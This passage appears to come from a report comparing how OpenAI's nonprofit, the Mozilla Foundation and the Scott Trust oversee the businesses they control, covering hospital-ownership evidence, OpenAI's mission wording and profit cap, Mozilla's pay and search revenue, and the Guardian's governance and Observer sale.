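Some of the best evidence comes from the US, where charities, companies and governments all run hospitals that do similar work. Horwitz, a health law scholar, studied every urban acute-care hospital in the country from 1988 to 2000 and sorted more than thirty services by how profitable they were. For-profit hospitals were the most likely to offer profitable services and government hospitals the most likely to offer unprofitable ones, with nonprofits often in between. For-profits also reacted more than the others when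 a service became more or less profitable.

Horwitz and the economist Austin Nichols later ran a similar comparison on data from 2014 to 2019, which Healthcare Economist (2022) summarises. Healthcare Dive reported that for-profit hospitals were 31.5% more likely to offer a profitable service than an unprofitable one, compared with 27.3% for nonprofits and 22.2% for government hospitals. On this measure, being a charity made a fairly modest difference, and nonprofits were slightly closer to for-profits than to government hospitals. For-profits were much more likely to offer heart surgery and less likely to offer emergency psychiatric care or treatment for addiction.

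These comparisons do not show any one hospital changing over time. The results on neighbouring hospitals are more useful. *Rural Hospital Ownership* (Horwitz and Nichols, 2011) found that nonprofits with more for-profit competitors nearby offered a mix of services more like a for-profit's. The study could not establish whether the competitors had taken the most profitable patients, leaving the nonprofits short of money, or whether those areas simply suited that mix of services.

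The pattern counts against Weisbrod's 1988 theory that nonprofit hospitals try to maximise care for the whole community, according to Healthcare Economist. Hospitals with that aim would presumably fill the gaps that for-profits leave. The finding is also a reason to worry about OpenAI, whose main competitors are for-profit companies.

More commercial income is not always bad for patients, because profit from a heart unit can keep a psychiatric ward open. Many nonprofit hospitals have such thin margins that providing a lot of free care may force them to drop services that poor patients need, according to Fierce Healthcare's *For-profit urban hospitals less likely to carry unprofitable service lines*. Horwitz and Nichols could not say which type of hospital offered the better mix of services, according to Medical Economics.

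Some evidence about hospitals that give up nonprofit status altogether is also reassuring. According to the Times-Republican's *From non-profit to for-profit* (2016), a study led by the physician Karen Joynt found that struggling hospitals improved their finances after becoming for-profit, with no decline in patient outcomes. The economist David Cutler, who wrote an editorial on the study, still worried that for-profits are good at finding what pays, which may have little to do with what society needs. The outcomes Joynt measured also provide little information about patients who need a service the hospital has stopped offering.

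In *Hospital Ownership and Financial Performance*, Shen, Eggleston and colleagues (2005) reviewed studies since 1990 and found that weaker methods tended to produce larger financial gaps between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals. This is a good reason to distrust dramatic claims about the effects of ownership, in either direction.

### OpenAI's mission statement

US charities describe their mission each year on Form 990. The table is based on *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026), which compares the wording in all of OpenAI's returns from 2016 to 2024.

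| Return | Wording of the mission |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Advance "digital intelligence" to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; spread the benefits widely; share plans openly |
| 2018 | OpenAI dropped the promise to share its plans and capabilities openly |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" became "humanity" |
| 2021 | OpenAI would "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" itself, instead of helping the world to build it |
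| 2022 | OpenAI added "safely", so that its AI "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2023 | No change |
| 2024 | OpenAI cut the statement to one sentence: to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |

The 2024 version does not mention safety or financial return. Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, noticed the change and took it as an explicit sign that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of the safety of its products.

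That reading is too strong. The word "safely" had appeared only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, although earlier returns also mentioned safe AI. OpenAI had publicly used almost the same short sentence since at least 2019, so it may simply have brought the 2024 return into line with its usual wording. Elsewhere in that return, OpenAI still referred to AI that "safely benefits humanity". But the 2019 version also said OpenAI would pursue the mission "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI", and OpenAI left that part out of the return.

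OpenAI's removal of "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" is more revealing. It kept that phrase in its tax returns for 2019 to 2023, when its business was already raising money from investors who hoped for a profit. Deleting the phrase made the mission statement more accurate, but the important change had happened years earlier, and the statement had not reflected it.

The rewording probably matters less in law than it seems. Willison notes that the Internal Revenue Service can use the statement to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission, but a charity's certificate of incorporation sets out its legal purpose. The passage from OpenAI's certificate quoted in the Harvard chapter referred to technology that would "benefit the public" and also did not mention safety.

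Still, the shorter mission statement gives directors less to rely on. Under the 2025 restructuring agreements, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions, a condition that Not For Private Gain (2026) calls the most important concession. A director who wanted to delay a model would have a stronger argument if the mission still included the word "safely".

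### The cap on profits

The 2019 cap limited first-round investors to 100 times their original investment, so one who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, as TechCrunch calculated. If that investor's share of the returns came to $5 billion, the $4 billion above the cap would go to the charity. Without a cap, the investor keeps all $5 billion, and the charity has only the value of its own shares.

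OpenAI negotiated the profit cap separately with each investor and expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. But *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, an online forum post, cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would instead rise by 20% a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged this change. If the increases compounded, a cap of 100 times the investment would double in about four years and pass 600 times after ten.

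When OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' returns in October 2025, Microsoft, the largest investor, was probably far from reaching it. Microsoft had invested about $13.8 billion, and its 27% stake in a company worth roughly $500 billion was worth about $135 billion, around ten times that amount. Ebrahim puts Microsoft's cap at 100 times its initial investment, though its later investments may have had a lower cap.

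The charity therefore gave up little that it could have collected soon. It lost a claim on the profits OpenAI would make if it became extraordinarily successful, which was the outcome the cap was for. In 2019 OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff. In return, the charity received stock then worth about $130 billion and the warrant for more shares. Whether this was a good trade depends on how large OpenAI becomes and on the caps in each investor's contract.

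### Spending, customers and rewards

The charity's own spending fell from $51.5 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to ProPublica. It fell mainly because most of the staff and research moved to the new business. The charity spent $1.3 million in 2022. In 2024 it spent $7.8 million, nearly all of it on grants.

Since the restructuring, the charity has had much more to give. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the board's chair announced an initial $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. The charity's 2025 grants totaled about $41 million, roughly 0.02% of its assets at the end of that year. It has no minimum annual payout because it is not legally a private foundation (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, 2026). Private foundations generally have to pay out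 about 5% of their assets each year.

One year of low giving is weak evidence of drift, since the charity received its shares only that October and can't spend their value until it sells some. What the charity funds also matters. Many of the 2025 grants paid for things such as job training for young people and mental health support for veterans, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). These are good causes, but funding them does little to check how OpenAI builds powerful AI, a task the charity could neglect even while giving away a great deal.

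The people OpenAI serves have changed too. It began without products or commercial revenue. In 2019 it said it could create the most value by working only on new technology, "not commercial products", but by 2020 it was building its first product. By December 2024 more than 300 million people used ChatGPT each week, most of them for free. Altman has called such use one of the most direct ways to fulfil the mission. That is reasonable, because a charity for all of humanity should want many people to benefit, but user numbers don't include the non-users whom a dangerous model could harm.

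The clearest change has been in staff rewards. In 2018 OpenAI's researchers earned salaries from a charity. From 2019 they could also receive a capped share of the business's returns, and since October 2025 staff have held ordinary stock, which has no such cap. Ebrahim also cites a report by the news outlet Platformer that OpenAI disbanded its "mission alignment" team.

### Did OpenAI need the money?

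OpenAI says it changed its structure to serve its mission. In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) said that it had raised $137 million in cash donations but had estimated by 2019 that building AGI would take about $10 billion. The charity received about $50 million in 2018, its best year for donations, and at that rate raising $10 billion would have taken about 200 years.

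Donations could not have paid for the plan, so it is hard to fault OpenAI for seeking investors in 2019. But the mission did not require OpenAI to build AGI itself. Its 2018 charter, quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, said it would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve the same result. A smaller laboratory could have studied safety and published its findings. It would have had less influence over the leading companies, which is a serious objection, but OpenAI needed billions because it chose to be one of those companies.

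The case for removing the cap is weaker. OpenAI had already raised more than $13 billion from Microsoft with a cap in place. It argued in December 2024 that investors wanted conventional shares for such large sums, and the terms of that year's $6.6 billion funding round support this. Two months after the restructuring, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment. Removing the cap probably helped OpenAI raise money, but nobody can know how much it could have raised with a higher cap.

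In OpenAI (2025), a letter to staff titled *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, Altman gave another reason for removing the cap. He wrote that it had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. This argument is partly self-defeating, because if competition keeps profits down, few investors will reach the cap, and keeping it should cost them little.

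OpenAI's reason for raising money had also changed. In 2019 it wanted billions of dollars to build AGI. By May 2025 Altman wanted hundreds of billions, and perhaps eventually trillions, to make its services available to everyone. Fortune (2025) reported him saying that a simpler structure would also make mergers and acquisitions easier. A company that defines its mission as serving more users will always need more capital, and each new investor will attach conditions to its money.

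Ebrahim points to charities that held larger stakes in companies than OpenAI's charity does. When the California health insurer Health Net became a for-profit company in 1992, regators required it to transfer 80% of its equity to a health foundation. The nonprofit Lenfest Institute owns The Philadelphia Inquirer, which is a public benefit corporation. Neither company needed nearly as much capital as OpenAI, so these examples don't prove that OpenAI's charity could have kept a majority stake. Ebrahim also goes too far in saying that the charity gave up nearly three-quarters of its control, because its special shares still let it choose the company's directors.

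The 2019 change looks like a defensible strategy, but the later changes look more like mission drift. OpenAI's original plan set limits that people could check, including no focus on commercial products and profit caps that would fall over time. OpenAI had reserved the right to update the structure, but it relaxed each of these limits in a way that brought in more money.

The directors may soon hear the same argument again. Inside Philanthropy reported that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, though it had not decided when. Before agreeing to the sale, the charity's board could ask how much of the new money will pay for safety work that no customer is asking for, and put the answer in writing.

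## Did the Mozilla Foundation keep control of the Mozilla Corporation?

The Mozilla Foundation, a US charity, has kept legal control of the company that makes the Firefox browser for more than 20 years. It is much less clear that its board used that control well. From 2020 to early 2024, Mitchell Baker ran the company while chairing the charity that owned it, and her pay more than doubled as Firefox kept losing users.

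### A charity that owns a browser company

Mozilla began in 1998 as an open-source project at the browser company Netscape, and its leaders set up the Foundation in 2003. In August 2005 the Foundation created the Mozilla Corporation, which it described as "a taxable subsidiary" that would develop and distribute its products, according to doc.surf's *Mozilla Foundation*. The Foundation owned all of the Corporation, so it could choose the directors without any other stockholder's agreement.

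The Mozilla Foundation's control of the Mozilla Corporation became indirect in June 2026, when a second charity, Mozilla.org, took over the company and the Mozilla trademarks. The Foundation appoints most of Mozilla.org's board, according to Mozilla. Mozilla's *The web is evolving. So are we* compares the new charity to an endowment that divides money among Mozilla's parts, which now include an email business, an AI start-up and a venture fund.

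The change also made the Foundation depend on money from Mozilla.org, which it is supposed to control. The Foundation used to charge the company royalties for using its trademarks, but Mozilla.org now owns the trademarks and gives the Foundation an annual grant. A dispute between the two seems unlikely for now, because all five of the Foundation's outside directors also sit on Mozilla.org's nine-member board. But this overlap means the directors largely oversee themselves, much as OpenAI's directors do.

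The Foundation's board has long overlapped with the Corporation's. Baker chaired both until 2025. Mark Surman, who led the Foundation's staff for 15 years and is now president of Mozilla.org, sits on both boards.

### Two decades of search money

Firefox is free, and Mozilla earns most of its money from search engines that pay to be the browser's default. In 2006, Google supplied 85% of the company's $66.8 million in revenue, according to *Mozilla Corporation*, a copy of an encyclopedia article. In 2022, the Mozilla Foundation reported $510.4 million in royalties for the whole group, most of it from search. Those royalties were about 86% of the roughly $593 million in total revenue given in Faster Than Normal's *The Deal That Built the Cathedral*. Eric Muhlheim, the company's finance chief, testified in 2025 that Google still supplied about 85% of Firefox's revenue.

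Mozilla has tried to find other income. In 2014 it replaced Google with Yahoo as the default search engine in the United States, but it went back to Google three years later. It then hoped that subscriptions and advertising would make up for falling search revenue. gHacks' *Firefox-maker Mozilla's boosted revenue significantly in 2023* (2024) points out that revenue from search, subscriptions and advertising all fell in 2023. Total revenue still rose that year, so the increase must have come from elsewhere, probably investments.

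The group had $658.5 million in Firefox-related income in 2024, and it has about $1.4 billion in reserves and no debt, according to Mozilla. Little of the income reaches the Foundation. It received $18.6 million in royalties from the company and other Mozilla businesses in 2023. Its programme revenue, mostly from these royalties, was $23.9 million in 2024, less than 4% of the Firefox-related income.

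Mozilla publishes combined audited accounts for the whole group, so outsiders can't easily tell which parts make or lose money, a complaint made in The Libre News' *Behind Mozilla's finances*. The directors presumably see more detailed figures.

The search income also led to a tax dispute. US charities generally pay no tax on royalties, but they do pay tax on profits from a business unrelated to their purpose. The Internal Revenue Service questioned how the Foundation had treated its search income from 2004 and 2005, before the company existed or when it was just starting. The Foundation settled for $1.5 million in 2012. By then the company was receiving the search money and paying tax on its profits. Mozilla Foundation's *Form 990* (2022), which covers 2021, reports $1.6 million of the Foundation's $20 million in royalties as taxable business income.

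A court case against Google posed a larger threat. In 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly, and the US government asked him to ban its payments for default placement. Muhlheim warned that such a ban could put Firefox out of business. In September 2025 Mehta banned exclusive deals but let Google keep paying, so Mozilla kept its main source of income. The final judgment limited default agreements to one year at a time, which makes that income harder to plan around.

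The case showed how exposed Mozilla was after almost 20 years of relying on one customer, Google, which also makes Firefox's biggest rival, Chrome. The Foundation's board can't be blamed for the lack of other buyers, since few companies could pay as much as Google. The board did let the company build reserves that would cover about two years of the group's planned spending.

### From unpaid to paid directors

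Like OpenAI, the Foundation began paying its outside directors only recently. The table uses the tax data in ProPublica's *Mozilla Foundation*.

| Year | Baker's pay from the company | What the Foundation paid its outside directors |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $994,000 | Nothing |
| 2016 | $1,054,536 | Nothing |
| 2018 | $2,458,350 | Nothing |
| 2019 | $3,046,617 | Nothing |
| 2020 | $2,698,800 | Nothing |
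| 2021 | $5,591,406 | Nothing |
| 2022 | $6,903,089 | $12,500 each; Helen Turvey $50,743 |
| 2023 | $6,223,660 | $40,000 each to two who served all year; Turvey $93,537; less or nothing to those who joined or left |
| 2024 | $6,098,858 | $37,174 to $60,828; Turvey $78,785 |

Not all of the Foundation's directors were volunteers before 2022. Bob Lisbonne, a former Netscape executive, received $92,000 to $96,000 a year from the Mozilla Corporation between 2015 and 2017 while on the Foundation's board.

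In 2021 the Foundation estimated that each of its six outside directors worked one hour a week. Together that is about 300 hours a year, roughly half the total for OpenAI's outside directors in 2023. It estimated that Baker also worked one hour a week for the Foundation, and 40 for the Corporation. The estimates are rough, but an hour a week leaves little time to question the finances of a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

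In Mozilla's *Building a team to fix the internet*, board members say the standard fee is $25,000 a year for the Foundation's directors, plus a little for committee work, and $200,000 for the Corporation's. A Foundation director who hopes to join the Corporation's board, where the fee is eight times as high, has an awkward incentive to stay on good terms with the people who run the Corporation.

Some directors have moved into management. Mohamed Nanabhay left the Foundation's board in September 2022 and now runs Mozilla's venture fund. Amy Keating and Raffi Krikorian, who both became directors in 2023, are now the group's chief operating officer and chief technology officer. Directors who might want a job from management are less likely to challenge it, though these appointees may well have been the best candidates and already knew the organisation.

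### Baker's pay and the loss of users

Baker's pay from the company rose almost sevenfold between 2014 and 2022, while the group's royalties rose 58% from the $323.3 million reported in Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Audited Financials 2014*. Firefox's share of browser use was close to 30% in 2009, but recent estimates range from 2.5% to 6%, according to Faster Than Normal.

Part of the increase reflects a bigger job, since Baker became chief executive in 2020, but her pay had already tripled by 2019. In 2022 the company paid her $6.9 million, equal to more than a third of the $19.8 million that the Foundation received in programme revenue.

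The board members who explained Mozilla's pay policy defended it as necessary to compete for talent. The company gave a 70% weight to pay at mid-sized technology companies and 30% to pay at nonprofits, and aimed for the 75th percentile of the combined data. The board members estimated that this put its executives at about the 60th percentile for the technology industry. Competing for talent is a reasonable argument for the policy when recruiting from another technology company, but a weaker one when paying a co-founder who had already been there for two decades. The policy also ties pay to what other employers pay, even if Firefox is losing users.

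The Foundation's directors knew what Baker earned because the Foundation's tax return reported it. As the Corporation's only owner, the Foundation could have chosen Corporation directors who would pay her less, or insisted that someone else chair the Foundation. It isn't publicly known whether the Foundation's board ever discussed either step.

Baker stepped down as chief executive in February 2024 but stayed on as chair (Brady, 2024, *Mozilla names new CEO as it doubles down on data privacy*). She wrote that the business and the wider mission "need dedicated full-time leadership" (Thurrott, *Mitchell Baker Steps Down as Mozilla CEO*). This is a good argument for separating the roles, and it applied equally in 2020.

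### The layoffs of 2020 and 2024

In August 2020 the company cut about 250 jobs, roughly a quarter of its staff, and closed its Taiwan branch. Baker, the chief executive, announced the cuts. The cuts may have been prudent, because the pandemic had reduced revenue and the company depended on a single customer. But the company doubled Baker's pay the following year, and by the end of 2021 the group's net assets were above $1 billion. The Foundation's board has not publicly explained what part it played in the cuts or the pay rise.

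The board is more clearly responsible for the Foundation's decision in November 2024 to cut 30% of its own staff and close its advocacy division. The Foundation's spending had grown from $23.3 million in 2021 to $41.2 million in 2024, and it ran a $4 million deficit that year, so it probably needed to reduce spending. However, it had also nearly doubled Surman's pay, from $344,483 in 2022 to $661,886 in 2023, although his title on the tax return stayed the same.

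Closing the advocacy division may also have weakened oversight of the company. The division's staff campaigned against harmful practices at technology companies, so they were well placed to notice any similar practices in Mozilla's own products.

### New boards and a new strategy

The largest changes to the boards came in February 2025, when Baker left both and each got its own chair. Nicole Wong, a former Google lawyer and White House technology official, became chair of the Foundation, and Kerry Cooper, a retail executive, became chair of the company. Mozilla said that 40% of the 16 directors across its boards had by then joined since 2022. Surman, who announced the changes, thanked Baker but gave no reason for her departure.

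Separating the chairs was a clear improvement, because the head of the Corporation no longer led the Foundation's board. The Foundation began paying directors in 2022, and over the next three years Baker gave up her roles and several new directors joined. Pay may have made the directors more assertive, but the new arrivals could explain the change just as well.

The Foundation's board was more visibly involved in Mozilla's move into AI. Mozilla's leaders proposed a venture fund and an AI company in 2021, and in 2023 the group's directors jointly refined the strategy, including its aim to show that open-source AI can be trustworthy. When the Foundation appointed Nabiha Syed as executive director in 2024, her first task was to expand its AI work, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *Growing our movement and growing Mozilla to shape the AI era*.

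Mozilla planned to spend about $650 million in 2026, including roughly $130 million (20%) on open-source AI. Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, who became the company's chief executive in December 2025, wants Firefox to become a "modern AI browser". Mozilla has promised that people will be able to use its products without AI features.

This could be mission drift, or a sensible response to changes in how people use the web. Mozilla says it judges every part of the group on both mission and money, and it aims to earn revenue from more sources. Those are good tests, but its published aims are broad, such as giving people "easy access to AI that is open". Without numbers and dates, the board will find it hard to say that the plan has failed.

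In October 2026 the company launched a version of Firefox for organisations. Mozilla's *Introducing Firefox Enterprise* (2026) promotes it as an independent option for institutions that rely on a few large suppliers. If it sells well, the revenue will help fund the company's own independence.

### An independent browser or a failing business?

The best argument for the Foundation's ownership is that Firefox still has its own browser engine, the software that turns a web page's code into what appears on the screen. According to Faster Than Normal, it is the only mainstream engine not owned by a company focused on advertising or selling devices. This matters because whoever controls the engines strongly influences how the web works. Opera gave up its own engine in 2013 and Microsoft in 2020, and both adopted Google's technology.

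An owner mainly interested in profit might have done the same, or sold Firefox. Mozilla instead spent $40 million more on software development in 2023 than in 2022, even as its search income fell. However, there is no public evidence that the Foundation's board had to resist a sale, and the engine depends largely on Google's money.

A better board might not have saved Firefox's market share. Google and Apple install their own browsers on the phones and computers that most people use, and Microsoft failed to sustain its own browser engine despite having far more money. Critics can still point to the loss of users, the continued dependence on Google and the years in which Baker held both roles.

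"Failing" is also an odd description of a business whose group more than quadrupled its net assets between 2014 and 2022. That growth may partly explain why the board was slow to act. Directors who looked mainly at the accounts would have seen a success, even though the number of people using an independent browser, a measure closer to the mission, was falling.

The board's record is weakest on executive pay and on who chaired the charity, because it could have changed both without winning back users. The Foundation's full ownership of the Corporation kept other owners from taking control of the browser, but it did not lead the directors to question the people already in charge.

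### How Mozilla differs from OpenAI

Mozilla has no outside investors, and it pays staff bonuses in cash because it cannot offer shares. Unlike OpenAI's board in November 2023, the Foundation's board could have replaced the company's chief executive without threatening anyone's shares. This makes the board's slowness harder to excuse, and suggests that removing investors from OpenAI would not by itself have produced close oversight.

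Google's position at Mozilla is the nearest equivalent to Microsoft's at OpenAI. Google, the Corporation's largest customer, has no seat on the board, but the business could close if it lost Google's payments. The Foundation may therefore have to consider what Google wants, even though it owns every share in the Corporation.

Mozilla is also far smaller than OpenAI. Its reserves of $1.4 billion are less than 1% of the value of the OpenAI Foundation's stake at the end of 2025, and a browser company does not need to raise tens of billions of dollars for computing power. Mozilla could afford to keep full ownership, but OpenAI probably couldn't once it had decided to compete at the frontier.

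The consequences of weak oversight differ even more between Mozilla and OpenAI. People who dislike Mozilla's changes to Firefox can switch browsers in minutes, and the Foundation could take years to separate two jobs without endangering anyone. An unsafe AI model could harm people who never chose to use it, so OpenAI's directors may have only weeks to act.

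## How does the Scott Trust control the Guardian without running it?

The Scott Trust, which owns the British newspaper the Guardian, chooses the paper's editor and approves its budget. It leaves the journalism to the editor and the business to a separate board. It can do this because it has a £1.35 billion fund that does not depend on the paper's profits, and because its purpose is narrow enough that people can usually tell when someone is breaching it.

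### A trust that became a company

C. P. Scott edited the Manchester Guardian (now the Guardian) for 57 years and bought it in 1907. He and his son Edward later died in quick succession, and the family faced death duties that could have forced a sale. In 1936 another son, John, gave up the family's financial interest and put all his shares into a trust. It was a discretionary trust, in which trustees decide how to use the property. Anthropic uses a different kind, called a purpose trust.

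The 1936 deed required the company to carry on "as nearly as may be upon the same principles" as before. Forgan (2011), who then chaired the trust, told a public inquiry into the press that this was still the only instruction the trust gave a new editor (*Witness Statement of Dame Elizabeth Forgan OBE*).

The trustees dissolved the first trust in 1948 because changes in the law seemed to have exposed it to tax, and they formed a new one. John Scott also gave up his exclusive right to appoint trustees, and from then on the trustees chose their own successors. At first this made little difference to who was in charge, since all eight new trustees had ties to the newspaper company and four were C. P. Scott's grandsons.

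In 2008 the trustees moved the shares into an ordinary limited company, still called the Scott Trust. In a statement quoted in *Guardian-owning Scott Trust to fold after 72 years* (Ponsford, 2008), they explained that a trust that is not a charity has a finite lifespan, and they wanted to protect the Guardian permanently. They also wanted to remove the risk that a change in inheritance tax could threaten the paper's independence.

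The company cannot pay dividends, and if it closes, its assets must go to a body with a similar purpose. Its constitution sets out that purpose, which the trust says nobody can alter. These rules make it very unlikely that a buyer could take over the Guardian or that an insider could profit from a sale. They offer less protection against directors who neglect the purpose. In 2008 the trustees who became directors also held all the new company's shares, so no outside shareholder could sue them. The Scott Trust also isn't a charity, so no charity regulator oversees it.

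### What the trust decides

The trust owns all of Guardian Media Group (GMG), the company that publishes the paper. The table shows how the trust's board and GMG's board divide their work under the trust's published rules (Scott Trust, 2025).

| Matter | Scott Trust | Guardian Media Group's board |
|---|---|---|
| Editor-in-chief | Appoints, can dismiss and sets the salary | May hear the editor's yearly presentation |
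| GMG's chair | Appoints | Two of its directors help to recommend a candidate |
| GMG's chief executive | Its chair gives a view | Appoints and sets the salary |
| Budget and three-year plan | Gives final approval and decides how much money to provide | Reviews, recommends and oversees |
| Selling a significant part of the Guardian, merging, or changing its business model | Must approve by 75% of its directors | Cannot proceed alone |

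As GMG's only shareholder, the trust can also remove any of its directors and has the final say if the two boards cannot agree.

Neither board decides what the paper publishes. The editor meets the trust once a year to discuss plans and review the past year's performance. Forgan explains that the trust can discipline an editor only by dismissing them. This discourages directors from meddling over an article they dislike, because they would have to be willing to fire the editor over it. It also gives editors a lot of security. Alan Rusbridger held the job from 1995 to 2015, which could mean that the trust chose well or that it was reluctant to use such a drastic power.

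The trust has better sources of information than OpenAI's board had in 2023. GMG's directors may tell it anything they know about the company, and the trust's chair attends GMG's board meetings without a vote. The trust also appoints the readers' editor, who investigates complaints about the journalism and reports directly to the trust. Directors who want a second opinion can take professional advice at the group's expense, according to the Scott Trust's *Corporate governance* (2022).

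Different people chair the trust and GMG, a separation that Mozilla lacked until 2025. The trust has also reduced managers' votes on its own board. In 2011 GMG's chief executive was a trust director, but under the current rules the chief executive attends meetings by invitation and cannot vote.

The editor still has a seat, however, and takes part in choosing the trust's chair, so the person the trust most needs to judge helps choose who leads that judgement. The directors reduce this conflict by holding some sessions without the editor. They have also become more careful about letting a retiring editor become chair. In 2014 the trust announced that Rusbridger would be its next chair, but he resigned from the board in 2016 before taking over. The current rules allow a retiring editor to become chair only in extraordinary circumstances and with the unanimous approval of directors who have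 no conflict of interest.

### Who the directors are and what they earn

The trust's directors still choose their own successors. Most serve five years and can stay for another five, though a member of the Scott family can serve for 20. One director is a Guardian journalist, whom the board appoints after an advisory staff vote. That director owes the same duties as the others and does not represent the staff.

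Term limits make it harder for the board to become a group of friends, and the trust advertises the job of chair. But no outsider can remove a director for performing badly.

The Scott Trust pays its directors modestly. In the year to March 2025, most received £14,000, one received £28,000, and the chair, Ole Jacob Sunde, received £68,000, according to the trust's *Annual Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* (2025). The editor, Katharine Viner, earned £602,000 for editing the paper and nothing extra for sitting on the board. The standard fee, about $19,000, is small enough that few directors would keep quiet to protect it. By comparison, three of OpenAI's outside directors each received $140,000 in 2024.

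The board normally meets four to six times a year, plus an away day. In 2021/22 it met eight times, and every outside director who served all year attended at least seven meetings.

### A fund that does not depend on the newspaper

For decades, profits from GMG's other businesses helped support the Guardian. The trust set up an endowment in 2008, and the group added much more to it in 2014, when it sold its 50.1% stake in the car-sales business Auto Trader for £619 million. The endowment was worth £1.35 billion in March 2026 (Ponsford, 2026, *Guardian grows revenue to record £282m boosted by US operation*).

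The endowment lets the Guardian lose money without relying on a rich owner or a large advertiser. In 2024/25 the business spent £24.3 million more cash than it brought in, about 2% of the endowment. If the investments earn 2% a year more than inflation, the trust could cover a shortfall of that size indefinitely. The paper can therefore keep its website free and ask readers to contribute. Readers paid £126 million online in 2025/26, so the endowment supplies only a small part of what the Guardian spends.

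An endowment can also make managers complacent. The group's funds fell from £838 million in July 2015 to £740 million in January 2016, and in March 2016 GMG planned to cut 250 jobs. It isn't clear how much of the fall came from the paper's losses, but the trust could not have sustained such a decline for long.

GMG now aims to break even, apart from what it calls strategic investments. This limit is useful but loose, because managers can describe many kinds of spending as strategic. Sunde called much of the 2024/25 outflow "deliberate investment in editorial capabilities and technology", according to MediaPost's *'The Guardian' Reports Worldwide Revenue Hike*. After a review in 2021, the trust also took the endowment away from the people who spend it and created a separate company to manage the investments. The Scott Trust Endowment (2024) reported that the transfer was complete.

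The OpenAI Foundation has far more money than the Scott Trust, but most of it is OpenAI stock. If the Foundation's board delayed a model and OpenAI's value fell by 10%, the Foundation would lose roughly $17 billion on paper. If the Guardian published a story that cost it 10% of its yearly revenue, it would lose about £28 million, or 2% of the Scott Trust's endowment. The Trust can therefore support a costly decision by its editor without much harm to its own wealth, whereas the Foundation's directors would shrink the charity's budget by slowing the company down.

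The Foundation could reduce this conflict by gradually selling stock and investing the money elsewhere. In principle it would keep control through its Class N stock.

### The sale of the Observer

In 1993 GMG bought the Observer, a Sunday newspaper founded in 1791. In 2024 the trust considered selling it to Tortoise Media, a much younger news company. That November, union members at the Guardian and the Observer passed a motion calling the sale a "betrayal" of the trust's commitment to the Observer, as quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024).

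Michigan Public (2024) reported that former Observer editors wrote to the trust about its "duty of stewardship" and saw "no crisis that could possibly justify a rushed sale". The Independent reported that staff also doubted the paper could survive under its new owner and feared its articles would go behind a paywall.

About 500 journalists began a 48-hour strike on 4 December. *Guardian strike* (Ponsford, 2024) reported that Sunde had offered new assurances about the paper's future hours earlier. The trust approved the sale in principle two days later. Sunde told staff in an email that the deal now met the criteria he had set out that week (Phillips, 2024, *Staff react with fury to the Observer sale*). The Guardian and Observer NUJ branch, which said 93% of its members had backed the action, was outraged that the trust had decided during the strike. The companies signed the deal on 18 December.

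*Sale of Observer newspaper to Tortoise Media agreed* (Jones and Saker-Clark, 2024) reports that the terms included £25 million of new investment and a commitment to keep printing on Sundays. The trust also bought enough shares in Tortoise to become one of its largest shareholders, and took a seat on its board. Tortoise promised to protect the Observer's editorial independence and follow the trust's liberal values. The trust argued that the two papers faced different problems, and that a new owner would give the Observer the money and digital presence it needed.

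The trust had the better case on the legal wording. Its main purpose is to protect the Guardian's finances and editorial independence. It also exists to promote press freedom and liberal journalism, but only where this is consistent with the main purpose. The trust never promised to keep the Observer for good, and Forgan had said 13 years earlier that the Observer shared the Guardian's principles but not "the specific injunction to perpetuity".

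The former editors' complaint about haste is harder to answer. The trust had more than £1.2 billion, so it could have kept the Observer for another year while it looked for other buyers or tried building the paper's website itself. Sunde's late assurances suggest that the strikers' pressure improved the terms.

The trust overruled most of its unionised journalists and got its way, which OpenAI's board could not do in November 2023. The journalists had no shares whose value depended on the outcome, and no company was offering to hire them all, as Microsoft had offered to hire OpenAI's staff. By striking, they lost up to four days' pay and could delay some work, but they could not take the newspaper elsewhere. The trust could therefore use its legal power, but this also meant that nobody could stop the directors if they were wrong about the Observer.

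The sale took effect in April 2025. Over the next year GMG lost about £18 million in print revenue from the Observer, but its total revenue rose by £6 million to £282 million, mainly because of growth in the United States. Its editorial staff fell from 913 to 865 through redundancies and transfers linked to the sale. The Guardian seems to have done well since the sale, as the trust's main purpose requires. These results don't show whether the Observer is better off, which was what the strikers disputed.

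### What depends on a narrow purpose

The trust's hands-off approach works largely because the trust exists to protect editorial independence, which means that owners, advertisers and politicians do not dictate what the paper publishes. By staying out of editorial decisions, the trust is already doing much of its job. OpenAI's directors have a mission that may require them to intervene, for example by stopping a release that the chief executive wants, and they cannot do that if they only choose a good chief executive and review the results once a year.

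A narrow purpose also makes breaches easier to recognise. If a manager tried to kill a story to please an advertiser, the editor would know and could appeal directly to the trust, bypassing GMG's board. OpenAI's mission is too broad to provide such a clear test. The Scott Trust had a similar problem with the Observer, because its second purpose is much broader than its first. Both sides said they were defending liberal journalism, and it was impossible to tell from the wording which was right.

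Relying on dismissal also suits a newspaper better than an AI company. A newspaper can correct a bad article the next day, and the trust can wait to see whether the editor's mistakes form a pattern. An AI company may be unable to undo the harm from an unsafe model, so its board needs powers short of dismissal that it can use earlier.

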